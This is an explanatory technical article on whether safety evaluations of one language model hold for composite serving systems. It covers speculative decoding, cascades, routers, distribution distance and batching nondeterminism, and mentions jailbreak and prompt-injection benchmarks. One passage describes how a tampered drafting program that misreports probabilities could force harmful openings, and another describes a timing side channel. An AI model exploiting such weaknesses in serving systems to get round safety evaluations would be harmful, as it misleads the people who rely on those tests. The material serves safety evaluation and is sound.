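# Do safety evaluations of one model transfer to composite serving systems?

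## What a safety evaluation measures and what a serving system can change

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model gives a certain kind of unwanted answer, such as instructions for a crime, a biased judgement, or a refusal of a harmless request. Testers give the model a fixed set of prompts, grade the answers and report a rate. They usually test one model at a time, but users of commercial services often get answers from a system that contains several. A small model may draft text for a large one to check, a cheaper model may answer if its answer looks good enough, or software may choose a model for each request. Such a service is a composite serving system, meaning that its output depends on more than one model or on a component that chooses between models. Whether a rate measured on a single model holds for the composite system depends on how much the system changes the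 probabilities of the possible answers.

### How a model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The serving software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of token probabilities, which Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, write in this form, with x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer:

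P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so one early token can determine what kind of answer follows. For example, an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token distribution. The software divides every score by the temperature T before computing the probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose that after a harmful request, a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. At temperature 1, the odds stay at 9 to 1. At temperature 0.5, they become 81 to 1, and "Sure" comes up about once in 82 draws. At temperature 2, they fall to 3 to 1, and "Sure" comes up about once in four draws. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called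 greedy decoding, so "Sure" never appears.

Many services also exclude unlikely tokens. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen, a family of open models with a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, whose developers recommend sampling from only the 20 most likely. The distribution over answers therefore depends on the settings as well as the model. The same model can produce harmful answers at quite different rates at temperature 0 and temperature 1.

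### What the evaluation estimates

*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, is a fairly typical collection of tests. It combines five existing benchmarks, which range in size from 100 plainly unsafe prompts to 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. One benchmark mixes safe and unsafe prompts to catch models that refuse too much. A language model grades the answers for every benchmark except the one on bias.

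The grader's label defines an event in the sense of probability theory, the set E of all answers that would earn the label "harmful" (or "refusal", or "biased"). For a prompt x, P(E | x) is the chance that an answer drawn from the model's distribution falls in E. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the prompt's elicitation probability. When an evaluation draws one answer per prompt, the fraction of answers that earn the label estimates the average of P(E | x) over the test prompts. The estimate holds for those prompts, that grader and that distribution.

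Testing one answer per prompt can miss harmful answers that appear under repeated sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Each model gave one greedy answer per request and then 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully under greedy decoding and 74.0% at least once in the 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A request counts toward the larger figures after a single harmful answer, so most of the sampled answers to it may still have been safe. Errors by the automatic judge could also inflate these figures, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of all requests as answered harmfully. Olmo's much lower figure, from the same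 judge, suggests that the judge's error rate is well below that. The greedy test therefore showed only that harmful answers were seldom the most likely ones, not that they were impossible.

### Three ways of combining models

Generating text with a large model is slow because each new token ordinarily needs its own pass through the whole model. Speculative decoding speeds this up. A small draft model, or drafter, proposes several tokens, and the large target model verifies them in parallel (Kong, Shavit and colleagues, 2026, *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*). An acceptance rule then determines which proposed tokens are kept. The target's next-token distribution is usually written p, and the drafter's q. The target is normally the model that the developer evaluated.

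A cascade runs a cheap model first and passes the request to a stronger one if the first answer seems inadequate. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) describes an early system, FrugalGPT, that learns an order in which to try the models and a set of scorers. After each answer, a scorer determines whether the answer goes to the user or the request goes to the next model.

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, distinguishes routing, which selects a model before any answer is generated, from cascading, which queries models in turn until one gives a reliable response. GPT-5, a widely used product, relied on routing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the product's safety report, a router sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated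 wishes. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals from live use, so how it divided requests could change after any test.

These arrangements affect the evaluated distribution differently. Speculative decoding with exact verification preserves it, because the acceptance rule corrects for the drafter's errors and the text has the same distribution as if the target had worked alone. Lossy verification, which keeps more of the draft for speed, blends the two models. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the result for one family of such rules, where each token comes from the mixture λp + (1 − λ)q. Here p is the target's distribution, q is the drafter's, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the target's share. Cascades and routers replace the distribution for some requests. If a router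 sends a prompt to a model that nobody evaluated, the evaluated model's probabilities have no bearing on the answer. In a cascade, a scorer checks the first model's answer before it reaches the user, so the answers that get through are a selection from what that model would have produced alone.

Most work on these methods concerns speed, cost and accuracy on ordinary tasks. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) notes that research on the theory and engineering of speculative decoding does not treat the method as a control on safety behaviour.

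### Measuring the difference between two distributions

Write P for the evaluated model's distribution over whole answers to some prompt, and S for the distribution of the answers that the serving system returns. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

TV(P, S) = max over all events E of |P(E) − S(E)| = ½ × Σ |P(y) − S(y)|

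The sum runs over all possible answers y. To see why the two expressions agree, let A be the set of answers that are more likely under S than under P. No other event has a larger gap, since adding an answer to A or removing one cannot increase S(A) − P(A). Both distributions sum to one, so the excess of S on A equals its shortfall outside A, and each is half of the total absolute difference.

The distance lies between 0 and 1. If it is at most d for a prompt, the probability of any event, such as a harmful answer or a refusal, differs by at most d between the two systems, however the grader works. If it is at most d for every prompt in a test set, the average rates over the set also differ by at most d. For example, if a model's true refusal rate on harmful test requests is 98%, a serving system within 0.01 of it on every request has a true refusal rate between 97% and 99%. Price and colleagues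 add that at a distance of 0.01, answers drawn from the two systems can be paired so that they are identical, word for word, 99% of the time.

If a router sends a given prompt to a second model with probability r, and to the evaluated model otherwise, then the distance TV(P, S) is r times the distance between the two models on that prompt. If the router diverts only 1% of all traffic but always diverts the same kinds of request, r is close to 1 for those requests, though an average over all traffic may make the router look harmless.

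Engineers often compare systems one token at a time, but small differences per token add up. Ji and colleagues prove that the distance over a whole answer is at most the expected sum of the distances at each token. The pairing argument gives a slightly tighter bound. If the two next-token distributions are within 0.001 of each other whatever the text so far, the draws at each step can be paired so that they agree with probability at least 0.999. Over 500 tokens, they agree throughout with probability at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so the distance over the whole answer is at most about 0.39. The distance reaches this bound if one system never produces some token and the other produces it with probability 0.001 at every step. The probability that the token appears somewhere in the answer is then 0 under the first system and about 0.39 under the second.

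Distances of this size occur in practice. Price and colleagues compared vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, using identical weights for a small Qwen model and the same sampling settings. On a request for a story about a robot learning to paint, the distance between their outputs grew with length and reached 0.586 at 500 tokens. That figure is an upper bound on how much any rate could differ, but it doesn't estimate how much a safety rate did differ, because two systems can word nearly every story differently and still refuse exactly the same requests. A small distance is therefore good evidence that an evaluation carries over, but when the distance is large, only a direct test of the safety behaviour can show whether it does.

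### Why a small distance says little about rare harms

The guarantee is additive, so it is weak for rare events. Suppose the evaluated model gives a certain dangerous answer with probability one in a million, and the served system is within a distance of 0.001 of that model. The bound then allows the served system to give that answer with probability as high as 0.001001, which is about one in a thousand and a thousand times the evaluated model's rate. Price and colleagues explain the measure with a more extreme case, in which an event is impossible under one distribution and has probability ε under the other, yet the distance between the two can be just ε.

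This matters in practice because deployed models are used so heavily. Angell and colleagues calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produce one harmful answer a day on average. If the chance is one in a thousand, the same traffic produces about a thousand. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Testers can't simply sample until the rare answers turn up, because plain sampling can't feasibly estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

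A limit on the ratio of the two probabilities would protect against this. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses such a limit to keep a model from reproducing protected works, and the same reasoning applies here. If no answer is more than c times as likely under S as under P, then no event is either, because the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it. With c = 2, a harm with a probability of one in a million under P has a probability of at most two in a million under S. Ratios also compound over an answer, but the limit on the harm stays proportional to the original risk. A limit of 1.001 per token grows to about 1.65 over 500 tokens, so the same harm rises to at most 1.65 in a million.

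Bounding the ratio is a stronger requirement than bounding the distance. A ratio of at most c implies a distance of at most 1 − 1/c, but a small distance does not limit the ratio. Bounding the ratio is also much harder, because a single answer that the served system can give and the evaluated model cannot makes the ratio infinite. Even sampling from the 30 most likely tokens when the evaluation sampled from 20 is enough to cause this. Exact equality meets both requirements, with a distance of 0 and a ratio of 1, so an exact acceptance rule supports a safety argument much more strongly than an approximate one.

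### Three questions for each arrangement

A sensible first question is whether the served distribution would equal the evaluated one if every calculation were exact. For speculative decoding, the answer depends on the acceptance rule, and for a cascade or a router, it depends on which model answers which requests. The second question is whether the distributions remain equal in the running software, where rounding, batching several users' requests together, and programming errors can all change the probabilities. Price and colleagues compared two serving programs that should have been identical in theory.

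Even when a service runs the same model that was tested, its prompts and settings may differ from those in the evaluation. An evaluation at temperature zero, on short prompts sent one at a time, is evidence about that configuration. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) argues that safety evaluations too often treat the serving configuration as fixed background. It recommends testing refusals at the batch setting the service uses, with ordinary capability questions as a control.

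## How exact verification reproduces the target model

Groups at Google Research and DeepMind independently devised the acceptance rule that makes speculative decoding exact, and both called it speculative sampling. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) published it in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, about two months before Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) did in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. On current hardware, a processor running a large model for a few users spends most of each step fetching the model's parameters from memory, so scoring five tokens in one pass takes about as long as scoring one. If a faster draft model proposes the next few tokens, the target model can check them all in roughly the time of a single step. The acceptance rule must use these proposals without letting the draft model's probabilities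 change the distribution of the output.

### One round of speculative sampling

As before, p is the target's next-token distribution and q is the drafter's. Chen and colleagues and several later papers swap the two letters. Both distributions already include the sampling settings, because using a temperature or restricting sampling to the top few tokens is the same as sampling normally from an adjusted distribution. In greedy decoding, the adjusted distribution puts probability 1 on the most likely token. One round goes as follows.

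1. The drafter generates K tokens one after another, each from q given the text so far. The software stores q for every position.
2. The target reads the text and all K draft tokens in a single pass. This yields K + 1 distributions p, one for each draft position and one for the position after the last draft token.
3. The software goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
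4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and all the draft tokens after it. It draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which is the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to one: r(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p(x′) − q(x′)).
5. If it accepts all K tokens, it draws one more, the bonus token, from the target's last distribution.

Step 4 must discard the later draft tokens because the drafter wrote them to follow a token that is no longer in the text. Each round adds between 1 and K + 1 tokens, and the next round starts from the lengthened text. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, a small target model produced a 38-token sentence in only nine passes.

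### A refusal with a badly aligned drafter

Suppose a user sends a harmful request, and the answer can begin only with "I", which opens a refusal, "Sure", which opens a compliant answer, or one other token. The target model assigns these tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, while the drafter, which is badly aligned, assigns them 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10.

| First token | Target p | Drafter q | Chance of acceptance | Drafted and accepted | Added after a rejection | Output |
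|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| "Sure" | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.114 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Other | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |

Over 1,000 such requests, the drafter proposes "Sure" about 700 times, and the software keeps about 80 of those proposals. It also keeps all 200 proposals of "I" and about 20 of the 100 others, so it accepts 30% of the drafts. "I" is the only token for which p exceeds q, so the residual distribution puts all its probability on "I", which becomes the replacement token in the remaining 700 requests. The final counts are 900 for "I", 80 for "Sure" and 20 for the other tokens, which match the target's proportions.

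Drawing the replacements from p, the distribution that the output should have, would make "Sure" too common. About 8% of the 700 replacements would be "Sure" as well, which would raise its share of the output from 8% to 13.6%.

### Why the output has the target's distribution

Both original papers give essentially the same short proof. A token x can enter the text in two ways. In one, the drafter proposes x and the software accepts it, which has probability

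q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

In the other, the software rejects whatever the drafter proposed and then draws x as the replacement. Let β be the total probability of acceptance, which is the sum of min(p(x′), q(x′)) over all tokens. Since p sums to one, the probability of rejection is

1 − β = Σ [p(x′) − min(p(x′), q(x′))] = Σ max(0, p(x′) − q(x′)).

This is also the denominator of r(x), so the two cancel, and the probability of a rejection followed by x is (1 − β) × r(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two ways together gives

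min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

If p(x) is at least q(x), the sum is q(x) + (p(x) − q(x)) = p(x). If p(x) is smaller, the sum is p(x) + 0 = p(x). The rejection probability, 1 − β, equals the total variation distance between p and q, which is 0.70 in the example.

The one-token proof extends to whole answers, even though the software tests a draft token only if it has accepted all the earlier ones in the block. Given any text so far, however it was produced, the next token has the distribution p. If a draft token is waiting at the next position, the drafter drew it from q given exactly this text, and the software tests it with a fresh random number, so the one-token proof applies. If the software has accepted the whole draft, the next token is the bonus token, which comes directly from p. If the last token was a replacement, a new round begins and the one-token proof applies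 again. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the same product of token probabilities as when the target works alone. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, state this result as an equality between the joint distributions of the entire output.

### What carries over from the evaluation

The served distribution thus equals the target's for every prompt. Refusal rates, bias scores, attack success rates and any other rate a grader can compute from the answers are the same for both, provided the service uses the same prompts and sampling settings as the evaluation.

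Exact verification also preserves the probabilities of rare events, which a small but nonzero distance between the system's output distribution and the target's would not guarantee. Suppose the target gives a dangerous token a probability of one in a million and the drafter proposes it 99% of the time. The software then accepts about one in 990,000 of these proposals, so the token appears about once in a million draws, as it would without the drafter. The system never outputs a token to which the target gives zero probability.

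Leviathan and colleagues point out that the output is guaranteed to match the target's distribution for any drafter "without restriction", even one that picks tokens at random. They also tested a simple table of which word tends to follow which as a drafter. On English-to-German translation, the target accepted about 20% of its guesses, enough for a 1.25-fold speedup. Even if a developer trained a drafter to comply with every harmful request, the served answers would still have the target's distribution.

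A bad drafter does slow generation. If each of the K draft tokens in a round has the same chance α of acceptance, the round produces (1 − α^(K+1)) / (1 − α) tokens on average. With four draft tokens per round, each target pass yields 3.4 tokens when α is 0.8 and 1.4 when α is 0.3, as in the example. The drafter that Chen and colleagues built for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took 1.8 milliseconds per token, while Chinchilla took 14.1. At that relative speed, drafting four tokens per round with a 30% acceptance rate would make generation about 6% slower than using no drafter.

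Measurements on harmful prompts fit this account. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, ran exact speculative decoding with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model drafting for an 8-billion-parameter one. The drafter made generation 1.81 times as fast on school mathematics problems and 1.65 times as fast on programming problems, but only 1.05 times as fast on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A pair of Llama models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with speedups of 1.76 and 1.85 on the ordinary tasks and 1.33 on jailbreaks. A likely reason is that small and large models disagree more about whether to refuse than about arithmetic, though differences in the length of prompts and answers could also contribute.

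Zhang and colleagues used the same experiments to test whether safety behaviour survived, scoring each system on a scale where 0 matches the drafter and 1 matches the target. Exact speculative decoding scored 1.02 and 0.91 on jailbreaks for the two model pairs, and 0.92 and 0.98 on prompt injection, an attack that inserts hostile instructions into the material a model is working on. With about 200 prompts per benchmark, chance could produce most of this scatter. For instance, if a target resisted 90% of attacks and its drafter 50%, sampling error alone would typically move the score by about 0.07. But six of the eight scores, counting the mathematics and programming tests, fell below 1, so the data do not rule out a small loss in the running software.

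Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on ordinary tasks. Chinchilla's summaries scored 0.112 without a drafter and 0.114 with one, on a measure of overlap with reference summaries. Its success rate on programming problems went from 45.1% to 47.0%, a difference of three problems out of 164. Comparisons of this size would reveal a large error in the acceptance rule, but they could not detect a change in behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers. For rare behaviour, the evidence is the mathematical proof, which assumes ideal arithmetic. Rounding and software faults can alter the probabilities in a real server, so Chen and colleagues claim equality only "within hardware numerics".

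### The drafter's probabilities must be the true ones

The proof assumes that the draft tokens were actually drawn from q. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) describes how the drafter in current implementations passes its whole distribution to the verification step. If someone tampers with the drafting program so that it always proposes "Sure" but reports a probability of only 0.05 for it, the ratio p/q is 0.08/0.05. This exceeds 1, so the software accepts every time and all the answers open with "Sure". A drafting program that reports false probabilities can therefore corrupt the output, even though malicious drafter weights cannot. An operator who obtains a drafter from elsewhere can avoid the problem by computing q and drawing the draft tokens in trusted software.

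Some drafters don't produce probabilities. vLLM, for example, can draft by looking up word sequences in a table, and its verification code can take these drafts without a distribution. The rule still works if the software treats the proposed token as having a q of 1. If a lookup table always proposes "Sure" in the three-token example, the software accepts it with probability 0.08. Otherwise it draws "I" or the other token in the ratio 90 to 2, so the output probabilities are again 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

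Another form of exact verification does not use q. *ReAnchor* (2026) describes a version in which the software draws a token from the target's distribution, p, at each position. It accepts draft tokens until one differs from the target's draw, then keeps the target's token and stops. Every output token is therefore drawn from p, and misreported draft probabilities cannot affect the output. However, the acceptance rate is lower. In the three-token example, the draft matches the target's draw with probability 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.10, or 23.8%, compared with 30% under speculative sampling.

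### Faster methods that keep the guarantee

Yin and colleagues prove that speculative sampling has the lowest possible average number of rejections among methods that test one draft, token by token, and reproduce the target's distribution. To get more speed from the same drafter, engineers must therefore judge several tokens together, draft more than one candidate, or give up exactness. Leviathan and colleagues describe an optional "lenience" setting that relaxes the acceptance rule for extra speed.

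Block verification judges several tokens together. *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. At every position, the target gives A a probability of 1/3 and B 2/3, and the drafter does the reverse. When the draft is AB, token-by-token testing rejects the A half the time because the drafter proposes A too often. But both models give the pair AB the same probability, 2/9, so block verification always accepts it. The drafter proposes AA four times as often as the target would, so block verification accepts that pair with probability 1/4 and otherwise writes B as the first token. On average, it accepts 11/9 draft tokens per pair, compared with 10/9 for token-by-token testing. In tests on Google's PaLM 2 models, block verification made generation 5% to 8% faster than token-by-token testing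 did.

Sun and colleagues prove that block verification reproduces the target model's distribution over complete answers, and their proof also gives a test for whether other verification rules are exact. In this test, the target model alone extends the tokens added in one round to a total of K + 1 tokens, where K is the draft length. The rule is exact if and only if these K + 1 tokens always have the target's distribution, whatever the models, the text so far and the draft length.

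Other methods draft several candidates for the same position, or a whole tree of possible continuations, so that at least one is likely to be accepted. Yin and colleagues prove that their multi-draft version is exact, and they cite proofs for two other designs: SpecInfer, which uses a tree, and a method that never redraws a rejected candidate. The guarantee depends on how the software tests the second candidate. Suppose that, in the three-token example, the software rejects the first candidate and has another, drawn independently from q. It must compare this one with the residual distribution r, which puts everything on "I", so it accepts the second candidate only if that candidate is "I". The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 44%, and the output distribution does not change. If the software compared the second candidate with p instead, "Sure" could also be accepted on the second try, which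 would raise its share of the output above the target's, to 13.6%.

### The limits of the guarantee

A composite system can have the same output distribution as the target model and still produce different text from the same seed. The seed is the starting number from which serving software generates the random numbers it uses for sampling, and without a drafter the same seed should give the same answer each time. Speculative decoding uses the random numbers differently, so Chen and colleagues did not expect identical outputs even from a correct implementation. Daliri and colleagues asked a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model whether NP-hard problems, a class of difficult computing problems, can be approximated efficiently. With the seed fixed, they got three different answers: one without a drafter, one with a 9-billion-parameter drafter and one with a 2-billion-parameter drafter. Similarly,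 the target alone might refuse a harmful request under one seed while the composite system complies, and the reverse might happen under another seed. One pair of differing answers is therefore not evidence of a fault, and a tester has to compare rates over many samples.

A different sampling method restores reproducibility. Daliri and colleagues draw one random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token i in the vocabulary, and the target picks the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ. This is an ordinary way to sample from p. The drafter uses the same random numbers with its own probabilities, so the two often pick the same token, but the target's choice doesn't depend on the drafter. In their Gemma test, the answer was the same with either drafter and with no drafter. By their formula, the acceptance rate in the three-token example would fall only from 30% to 29.9%, although the loss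 can be larger for other distributions. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) extends the method to several drafts. According to that paper, changing the drafter under SpecInfer can change the text even when the proposed tokens stay the same, because the acceptance rule uses the drafter's probabilities.

The dependence on the drafter also complicates outside audits. *DiFR* (2025) proposes that an auditor check a provider by recomputing each token from the seed and the model's scores. When the provider uses speculative decoding, its server must also record whether each token was accepted, a replacement or a bonus token, because it uses the random numbers differently in each case.

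Timing can leak information even when the text is exact. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used the number of tokens produced per step, or the size of the encrypted packets, to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Their accuracy was over 75% at temperature 0.3.

The proof covers only the text that remains after verification. vLLM replaces rejected draft tokens with a placeholder and filters them out before it returns any output. If a chat program displayed draft tokens as they arrived, 70% of users in the three-token example would first see "Sure", and for most of them the word would then change to "I". The danger is greater when the model operates other software. If a system began to carry out a drafted command, such as deleting a file, before the target had checked it, the system would be acting on the drafter's distribution, and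 a later rejection would not restore the file.

Exact verification also reproduces the target's faults. In the example, 8% of the answers still open with "Sure". A perfectly aligned drafter would not lower that figure, because the acceptance rule corrects for the drafter's good preferences as fully as its bad ones. If the target has a harmful behaviour that its evaluation missed, the composite system has it at the same rate.

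## Rounding, batching and software faults in running servers

The proof that speculative decoding is exact assumes unlimited numerical precision. GPUs store each number in a fixed number of bits and round the result of every operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in model serving, the representable numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Starting from 256 and adding 1 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. GPU programs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes these errors much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

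### How a busy server changes the arithmetic

Every score that a model computes depends on many long sums. A kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, often splits a long sum into parts, adds the parts in parallel and combines the results. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that how a kernel splits a sum often depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from real code, in which the batch size determines the number of splits and therefore which stored results the kernel adds together first. The serving software also chooses between kernels. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that this choice can depend on the number of tokens in the batch, and that two kernels can round the same sum differently.

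Other users' requests affect a prompt's scores only by changing how the server groups the sums for that prompt, not through their content. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores when the server is lightly loaded and when it is busy.

Speculative decoding changes the arithmetic even with a single user, because the target model processes several draft tokens in one pass instead of producing one token at a time. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, computed scores for the same text both ways. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and default settings, the two sets of scores were identical in only 53 of 384 comparisons on vLLM and 59 of 384 on SGLang.

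### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most of these differences have no visible effect. Under greedy decoding, a rounding error changes the output only if the two most likely tokens are almost tied. But an answer contains hundreds of tokens, and each depends on the ones before it, so one change can affect the rest. Gond and colleagues ran 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two answers to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

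Xin and colleagues measured how much server load affects correctness by giving two larger models 1,319 school mathematics problems under greedy decoding at three load levels. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Each model's accuracy still stayed within about 0.3 percentage points across the three loads, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out.

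Greedy decoding exaggerates the effect of rounding on any one prompt. Suppose rounding shifts every score by at most 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of each token then changes by a factor of at most e^0.02, or about 2%. If the first five tokens determine whether the model refuses, the probability of a refusal changes by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. Because the limit is on a ratio, rare harms stay rare. Greedy decoding has no such limit. If "Sorry" scores just above "Sure", a tiny shift can make the model always answer a prompt that it used to always refuse.

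The limit at temperature 1 is too loose to be useful for long answers, because it compounds to e^10, or about 22,000, over 500 tokens. Price and colleagues compared vLLM with SGLang and found that small differences do accumulate in the wording.

### Batching and refusals

Kadadekar ran four experiments at temperature zero to test how often batching changes a refusal. The first used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and produced 31,410 graded answers. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions about bias, and the capability prompts, used as controls, tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the capability labels.

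Grading errors may explain much of that gap. One reviewer read 63 answers whose labels seemed to have changed and found 17 real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were errors by the automatic grader, which could misread a reworded refusal. Correcting for these errors gives an overall rate of about 0.16%, close to the rate for capability labels. No second reviewer checked these judgements.

In the second experiment, which covered 15 models and 127,224 records, safety labels changed about as often as capability labels overall (a ratio of 0.94). The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. The type of alignment training did not predict which models' safety labels changed most. How often batching changed a model's wording at all was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91. An automatic grader assigned these labels by looking for set text patterns, so the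 rates may again be too high.

The changes had no consistent direction. Across the 15 models, 159 answers moved from compliance to refusal and 81 moved the other way. In the third experiment, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe answers. Neither imbalance is strong evidence of a general tendency, because the changes may not be independent. A prompt that is close to a tie can flip in several batch conditions and be counted each time, so a few prompts could produce most of the total. The third experiment found no overall effect on safety, but it could have missed any effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch.

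In the last experiment, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 answers whose labels had changed in the first experiment, using one type of GPU. Standard vLLM reproduced 22 of the 55 label changes. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, neither the labels nor the text changed. This is good evidence that the order of arithmetic caused these changes, though only for three small models under greedy decoding.

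### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the load. *CoRun* (2026) describes how such a kernel keeps splitting sums in a large batch, even though the GPU already has enough parallel work. Gond and colleagues measured the slowdown in SGLang with 11 simultaneous requests. Ordinary generation produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 requests needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

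Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, avoids most of this slowdown with a method modeled on speculative decoding. The server generates tokens with its ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in a pass of fixed size, which always adds numbers in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point and continues from there. Both passes use the same model, so only rounding can cause a mismatch. Requests that don't need repeatable output skip the check. In the test with 11 requests, the server produced 911 tokens per second.

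Detent, the newer system by Xin and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels but fixes the few values through which the batch affects which kernel runs. In tests on two models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the ordinary server. The built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as ordinary serving.

These deterministic modes do not always work. Qin and colleagues tested them while varying the batching, the splitting of long prompts into chunks, the reuse of stored results, and whether tokens were processed in a single pass or one at a time. On the Llama model, three of the four configurations gave identical scores in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed in every category.

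A server can be perfectly repeatable and still differ from the one the developer evaluated. Qin and colleagues use a definition of determinism that requires results to be the same every time, but not to be correct. Detent's outputs match only within one deployment and one set of fixed values. An operator would therefore need the same hardware, software version and kernel settings as the tester to reproduce an evaluation exactly.

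### What vLLM guarantees

*Speculative Decoding*, a page of vLLM's documentation, describes the method as lossless in theory, up to the precision of the hardware. For the implementation, it cites one kind of test showing that samples from the acceptance code converge to the target model's distribution, and another showing that greedy output is the same with and without speculation. However, vLLM does not guarantee stable token probabilities, so the same request can produce different outputs on different runs. The page lists floating-point precision and batch size as reasons why output with speculation may differ from output without it.

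The guarantee therefore applies to the distribution, not the exact text. In a proposed change to the acceptance code, vLLM contributors wrote, "The distribution is the intended contract".

Both kinds of test can miss faults. A test of the acceptance code in isolation can pass while the rest of the server supplies it with the wrong probabilities, and a greedy comparison cannot reveal a fault that appears only at higher temperatures. Accuracy checks are too coarse to cover what these tests miss. LiuXiaoxuanPKU (2025), in *[V1] [Spec Decode] Support random sampling for spec decode*, added sampling above temperature zero to vLLM's newer engine and checked it with a mathematics benchmark. At temperature 1, the model scored 63% without speculation and 62% with it, which would not rule out a change in rare behaviour.

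### Misaligned text in batches

Some faults break exactness outright. One group arises when a server applies speculative decoding to several requests at once. In each round, the target accepts a different number of draft tokens for each request, so texts that were the same length become different lengths. GPU code needs rectangular arrays, so the software must pad the shorter texts, then update the position number of every token, the mask that marks the padding, and the cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens.

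In *Batch Speculative Decoding Done Right*, Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025) found errors in two public research programs, BSP and DSD. BSP masked out rejected tokens but did not keep position numbers consistent between rounds. DSD added new padding in each round without removing the old, and its padding, position numbers and cache became misaligned. The programs' output contained repeated words and symbols for unknown tokens.

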